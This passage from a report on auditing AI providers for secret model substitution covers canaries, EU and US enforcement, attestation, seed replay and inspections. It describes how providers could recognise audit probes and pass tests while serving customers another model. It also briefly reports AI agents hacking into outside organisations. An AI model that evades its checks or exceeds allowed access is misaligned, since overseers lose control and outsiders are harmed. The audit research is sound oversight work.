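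Spreading the test requests over many ordinary accounts makes them harder for the provider to recognize. This works only if the provider can't link the accounts through payment details, network addresses or timing. The accounts also have to resemble those of the customers the auditor cares about. If a provider substitutes models only for its largest customers, a hundred new accounts that each spend a dollar will get the right model every time.

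An auditor can keep the provider from recognising an audit by using prompts that customers have already sent and the answers they received. For open-weight models, the auditor could score these answers with the rank test or API-TAIL, neither of which needs repeated answers from the endpoint. The auditor would have to trust that the customers' records are genuine, know what settings they requested, and get their permission to read what may be private text. The sample also has to be representative, because the results are weak evidence about the service received by customers who didn't contribute.

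Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues combine hidden questions with answers collected in advance. The auditor includes k "canaries", questions whose true answers are already known, for example from ordinary use of the service. If the provider alters *a* of its n answers and fails to recognise each canary with probability u, the chance of catching it is

1 − (1 − ua/n)ᵏ

In a conventional fairness audit, the chance of catching a provider that alters its answers can be tiny. A provider can hide a gap of one percentage point between two equal-sized groups in a 400-question audit by altering only two answers. With five canaries and u = 0.8, the auditor would catch this about 2% of the time.

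The researchers therefore have the provider answer a much larger set of questions, and cryptography lets the auditor read a random sample of the answers without the provider learning which ones. A provider that wants to cheat then has to falsify answers throughout the larger set, which often roughly doubled the chance of detection in the researchers' simulations. The method needs the provider's cooperation. A provider trying to hide model substitution would know that the whole set belonged to an audit and could answer all of it with the claimed model. The canaries could still expose a difference between the audit answers and ordinary service, but a language model's answers vary, so the auditor would need enough canaries for a statistical comparison.

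The argument from recognisable probes shows what a provider could do, but not how often providers do it. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026), which analyses what auditors can detect at different levels of access, assumes that developers avoid falsifying outputs outright because getting caught could bring severe penalties. They have less to fear from changes they can describe vaguely, for example as "post-processing". A system that gives auditors a different model would be hard to explain that way. Somebody has to build and maintain it, so its code and the messages about it could prove intent, which a failed test does not, but an outside auditor can't see that evidence.

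## Whether regulators could rely on black-box checks

Regulators can often demand the internal code and messages that an outside auditor never sees. They still have to decide whom to investigate, and a black-box test can help with that even when its result would not justify a penalty.

### What a regulator has to prove

Take a regulator that evaluated a company's model in January and suspects in June that customers are getting answers from a different one. Before penalising the company, it would normally have to establish:

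- what the company promised, or what the law required of it
- that the service ordinary customers received was different
- when this happened, and roughly how many customers it affected
- that the company was responsible, and not a relay or cloud host in between

Some laws also require proof that the company acted intentionally or negligently.

A black-box test mainly provides evidence of how the service behaved. Repeated tests help date a change, and comparing the company's own endpoint with a relay's can show where a difference arises. Evidence of what the company promised has to come from contracts and documentation, and evidence of intent usually has to come from inside the company.

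The regulator also needs a record of what it evaluated. The simplest record is a hash of the weights, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single weight. But an outsider can't compute the hash of a model running on someone else's server, and a matching hash would not rule out other changes. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, for example, have the same weights but different safeguards. A useful record would therefore include the system prompt, sampling settings, safeguards and rules for passing requests to other models. It could also include the model's answers to a private set of prompts, so that the regulator could send the same prompts to the public service in June.

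### Powers and standards in the EU

The European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. Under *Article 91* of the Act, the Commission can demand a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Under *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if that information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks.

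To evaluate a model under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask for the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model and any access that employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging of what the evaluators do. This protects the evaluators' prompts, but the provider still knows that an evaluation is under way because it has to set up the access. To see what ordinary customers get, the Commission would also have to test the public service without announcing it.

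The conditions get stricter at each step.

| Step | Legal condition | What a failed black-box test could add |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Necessary for assessing compliance | A reason to choose this provider and these questions |
| Evaluation of the model | Information is insufficient, or there is a systemic risk to investigate | Evidence that the provider's account is incomplete |
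| Urgent interim measures | Risk of serious damage, and an infringement at first sight | Evidence of a difference, but rarely of danger |
| Fine | Intentional or negligent infringement, after a chance to reply | Supporting evidence |

Neither of the first two steps requires a particular level of suspicion, so the AI Office doesn't need a failed test to begin. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Constantin (2026) cites a Euronews report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their AI agents hacked into outside organisations. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. The investigation began with these documents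 and known incidents, not with black-box tests. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers what companies do while testing models.

Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. None of these texts expresses the standard of proof as a probability. In competition cases, which follow a similar procedure, EU courts expect precise and consistent evidence and give the company the benefit of the doubt.

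A regulator may be able to use a set of secret test prompts in only one case, because the provider's right to reply involves access to the evidence. The provider can see the documents mentioned in the preliminary findings, apart from confidential parts, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file. Those experts will question the list of legitimate settings and the false-alarm rate, so the regulator should set both before collecting any answers and keep the raw answers.

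The AI Act also has no general ban on answering with a different model from the one named. Substitution might break the Act's rules for general-purpose models if, for example, the provider gave the Commission false documentation or released a model without a required risk assessment. A relay or host that only serves another company's model may not count as the model's provider. Customers of such companies would have to rely mainly on contract law and rules against misleading commercial practices.

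### Deceptive claims in the United States

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. Under a 1983 Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who act reasonably and if it concerns something that matters to their choices. Charging for one model while secretly running a cheaper one fits that description well.

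The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive. It can demand documents early in an investigation, and needs "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law before it files a complaint. To win, it has to show that a violation is more likely than not. It also expects companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before they make them, so it could ask a provider what evidence it has that an endpoint serves the named model. A first case often ends with an order to stop, and the company risks civil penalties if it disobeys.

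"More likely than not" means a probability above 50%. In the earlier example, where 5% of endpoints substituted another model and 10% had unusual but honest settings, only about 24% of the endpoints that failed two tests were substituting. That is a good reason to send a company questions, but it is well below what either legal system requires for a penalty. US federal courts also consider a method's known error rate when deciding whether to admit expert evidence, and few of the tests described here have a well-established error rate.

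### Which claims outside tests can settle

| Claim | Enough to open an inquiry? | Enough for a sanction without inside evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Yes, if the endpoint keeps failing with new prompts | Perhaps, for a relay that replaces every answer; no for partial substitution or a developer's own service |
| Precision | Sometimes, if the host promised a particular format | No |
| Constancy | Yes, if the provider promised a fixed version | No, because new hardware can have the same effect |
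| Billing | Yes | Yes, if charges contradict the provider's own counts and prices; no for hidden reasoning |
| Data handling | Yes | Yes for data that leaves the customer's device; no for training or later storage |
| Marking | Yes | Yes for images, if the provider's own public detector misses them; for text, only with access to a reliable detector |

The evidence is strongest for billing and data handling because it can consist of records that the provider's systems produced. Showing that a gateway charges 62.8% more than its own token counts and prices imply doesn't require a theory of how language models behave. Similarly, if a recorded request carries a user's prompt to an unnamed company, the chatbot's operator can dispute what its privacy policy meant but can hardly dispute that the prompt was sent there.

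Black-box checks infer a model's identity from many answers, so they depend on ruling out other explanations. In Fang and colleagues' audit, one relay's answers disagreed with those of the official Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 43.8% of factual questions, about ten times the most they expected from an honest endpoint. Suppose such a relay also matched another model's fingerprint and did far worse than the official service on hard mathematics. A hidden system prompt might explain one of these results but would be unlikely to explain all three. A court could reasonably find substitution more likely than not, especially if the relay's operator had no records of buying access to the model it sold.

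Promises about precision and constancy are harder to judge because ordinary software or hardware differences, such as Parasail's change of hardware supplier, can look like broken promises.

### Enforcement cases so far

No regulator appears to have relied on a black-box test to penalise an AI provider for substituting a model. The closest cases concern other claims.

In South Korea, investigators detected DeepSeek's app contacting ByteDance's servers, although the regulator's final findings also relied on documents from DeepSeek. In the United States, the FTC brought a case in 2025 against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The complaint cited independent testing in which the detector was 53% accurate on general-purpose text. Outsiders can test such a claim by giving the detector texts whose origin they know.

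The Volkswagen case shows how outside measurements and official powers can work together. The company spent more than a year blaming technical problems for the high emissions that researchers had measured on the road. In September 2015, it admitted using the cheating software after US regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation.

### The case for deeper access

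In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need to see inside AI systems. Their main points are:

1. Auditors who can only send prompts will try a tiny share of the possible inputs and may miss rare failures.
2. With the weights, they can search systematically for inputs that cause harmful behaviour, study the model's internal activity, and retrain it to see which abilities its safeguards are hiding.
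3. With documents, training data and internal test results, they can trace where a problem came from and learn what the developer already knew.

The researchers answer the worry about leaks by proposing safeguards such as secure on-site access and legal agreements.

These arguments are mostly about whether a system is safe, which is harder to establish than which model is answering. An auditor looking for a dangerous failure may need to find one prompt in a billion, whereas many ordinary prompts can reveal a completely different model. The first point is therefore weaker against tests of identity, for which the main problems are partial substitution and providers that recognise the auditor. In the conference version of their paper, Cai and colleagues call software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable" for detecting substitution. That is fair for rounded weights and small mixtures, but too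 sweeping for complete swaps between different models, which several tests detect almost every time.

Defenders of black-box checks can reply that the checks are cheap and independent and need nobody's permission. An API-TAIL audit costs under 16 cents in fees, so testing 1,000 endpoints for open-weight models every week would cost less than $8,500 a year, plus computing time and staff. Anyone who doubts the result can repeat the test. Black-box checks also examine the running service. Access to the weights isn't enough for that, because a company could give inspectors the right weights and serve customers from different ones.

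### Attestation by trusted hardware

Some processors have a protected area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. They can produce an attestation, a signed statement about the software running there. For a language model, it would work roughly like this:

1. The chip maker gives each processor a secret signing key.
2. The processor computes a hash of the software it loads into the protected area, and that software computes a hash of the model's weights.
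3. The customer sends a random number, and the processor signs it together with the hashes. The random number stops the provider from reusing an old statement.
4. The customer checks the signature with the chip maker and compares the hashes with the published ones.
5. The customer's encrypted connection ends inside the protected area, so the answers come from the attested software.

A regulator that recorded a model's hashes in January could use attestation to confirm in June that the service was still running the same weights and software. The attested software could also count tokens and apply the system prompt, so the same check would cover billing and hidden prompts.

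Cai and colleagues measured the cost with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a single Nvidia H100 processor.

| Measure | Requests at once | Without protection | With protection | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9.2% |
| Time to first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16.2% |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15.4% |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 2.9% |

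The last row matters most to a busy provider, which serves many customers at once and charges by the token. The largest models run on many processors, so their overhead could differ.

Attestation requires customers to trust the chip maker instead of the provider. The software's hash is informative only if someone independent can inspect the code behind it, and a trustworthy source has to publish the correct hash for the weights. The provider also physically controls the machines. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack in which someone with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract signing keys from protected servers and use them to undermine attestation. Providers could also attest only the regulator's connection and serve everyone else from ordinary machines. Customers can prevent this by having their software check the attestation each time it connects.

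### Replaying answers with a shared seed

Ordinary tests have to allow for random choices. *DiFR* removes most of this randomness by having the provider and the verifier use the same seed, a number from which software generates all its supposedly random values. Many serving programs choose each token by adding random noise *g* to its logit *z* and taking the highest total:

token = the *i* with the largest zᵢ + T × gᵢ

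Here T is the temperature. With the right kind of noise, each token is chosen with exactly its softmax probability. Suppose the temperature is 1, three tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0, and the seed produces noise of −0.3, 1.1 and 0.4. The totals are then 1.7, 2.1 and 0.4, so the model must choose the second token.

The verifier feeds the prompt and the provider's answer through its own copy of the model and calculates these totals at every position. If the provider's token has the highest total, it scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the gap between its total and the highest one, up to a fixed maximum. The first token in the example would score 0.4. Rounding differences occasionally change which token an honest provider's model chooses, but usually only when two totals are nearly tied, so the gaps stay small.

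*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) found that when the provider was honest, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The table gives AUCs (0.5 is no better than guessing) for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the paper's three models.

| Change | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 0.978 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8-bit storage of intermediate results | 0.832 | 0.922 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
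| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1 | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

Three hundred tokens is about one ordinary answer. The small temperature change was hard to detect because the researchers had accepted several kinds of hardware as legitimate, which added harmless variation. When the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect this change too.

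A second version compares compressed copies of the model's internal numbers and can detect 4-bit weights from two tokens. It can't prove that the claimed model wrote the text, because a provider could generate an answer with a cheaper model and then run it through the claimed model to get the numbers. But running the claimed model would use up most of the savings.

Both versions need the weights, so an ordinary customer can't use them on a proprietary model, though a regulator that obtained the weights under Article 92 could. For the first version, the provider also has to reveal its seeds and its exact method of choosing tokens. At temperature zero there is no noise, so anyone with the weights can run this version without the provider's help, but a dishonest host could serve the right model at that setting and a different one at other settings.

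The researchers tried this in November 2025 on five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's answers were close to those of the 16-bit original, and SiliconFlow's were consistent with the FP8 format it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the difference. An inspector would therefore still have to work out the cause of a difference, even with this far more sensitive test.

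### Cryptographic proofs

In principle, a provider could attach a mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer. Zero-knowledge proofs can do this without revealing the weights or requiring trust in a chip maker, but they are slow to compute. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that took about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. At that rate, proving a 300-token answer would take about nine days. An earlier system needed 803 seconds to prove each step of a 13-billion-parameter model, plus 986 seconds of preparation.

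The computation these proofs require may have fallen since, but it would have to fall by a factor of thousands before a provider could prove every answer. Proving a few randomly chosen answers would take less computation. The regulator would still need to know that the model in the proof was the one it had evaluated.

### Assessors inside the companies

People with access to a company's systems can read the code that routes requests and question the engineers who wrote it. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would get access similar to an employee's. The company compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo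 Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

Unlike bank examiners, who have legal powers, these assessors depend on agreements with the companies they examine. The announced terms don't require them to check that customers get the model, precision or token count they pay for, although some of them could probably check this.

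The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six US companies signed in September 2026, will bring in another group of auditors. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by 31 January 2027. The accord sets no date for the auditors to finish. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves". A regulator could learn from these auditors' reports, but a company that hires its own auditor has some influence over what the auditor looks at.

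### Screening first, then inspecting

A regulator could combine the two approaches by using outside tests to choose targets and inspections to settle the facts:

1. Each host declares the number format, default settings and system prompt for every model it serves.
2. The regulator tests public endpoints regularly through ordinary accounts, and retests any that fail with new prompts.
3. If an endpoint fails again, the regulator asks the host for an explanation and records.
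4. If the explanation doesn't hold up, inspectors examine the servers and logs.
5. Inspectors also visit some hosts at random, including ones that passed.

The declarations would make the tests fairer and more powerful, because the auditor could compare each endpoint with its declared setup instead of allowing for every legitimate setup. If the earlier example were scaled up to 1,000 endpoints, two rounds of testing without declarations would leave about 134 suspects: 32 that substitute another model, 100 with unusual settings and two flagged by chance. With accurate declarations, most of the 100 should pass, and the regulator would have perhaps 40 hosts to question instead of 1,000. The tests would miss another 18 endpoints that substitute a model, which is one reason for the random visits.

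Regulators can resolve many cases from records, without an inspection. A relay that sold a billion tokens of Claude should have invoices for about a billion tokens from Anthropic or an authorised seller.

Inspectors can also avoid recognisable probes by checking past requests instead of sending new ones. If a host has to keep the prompt, answer and seed for each request, it can't know when it answers which requests inspectors will later replay. If it substituted 10% of answers and a DiFR replay reliably identified each substitute, checking 30 randomly chosen answers would have a 96% chance of finding at least one. The host could falsify its logs, but customers who had kept their own copies could expose that.

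Keeping such logs conflicts with promises not to store prompts, and many customers would object to inspectors reading them. A host could keep logs only for customers who agree, but it could then treat those customers better than the rest. Attestation avoids this conflict because nobody has to store the conversations.

A more serious objection is that the screening catches only careless providers. A provider that recognises the regulator's accounts will pass every test and may advertise the result. Random visits reduce this problem, but the EU's current rules don't clearly allow them. Article 92 permits an evaluation only when the information already supplied is insufficient or there is a systemic risk to investigate. A random check of whether customers get the right model may meet neither condition.

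The fines may also be too low to deter a company that expects to pass the checks. If substitution broke the Act, it might still save a large company 1% of its annual turnover. With a maximum fine of 3% of turnover, the expected fine would exceed that saving only if the chance of being fined were above one in three. Losing customers after a public finding could be a stronger deterrent.

The scheme also works poorly for both anonymous relays and large developers. Black-box tests are most useful against anonymous relays, because testers can compare a relay with the official endpoint, but a regulator may not be able to find out who runs the relay. Large developers are easy to find and inspect, but outsiders have no independent reference for their proprietary models. Investigations of these developers are more likely to start with an incident or an insider, and the AI Office has opened channels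 for whistleblowers and complaints.

Companies that host open-weight models are the best candidates for black-box checks, because regulators can usually identify them, anyone can download the reference model, and many hosts already publish their number formats. An agreed default for precision and a standard way of choosing tokens, which Karvonen and colleagues recommend, would make outside tests and inspections easier to interpret.
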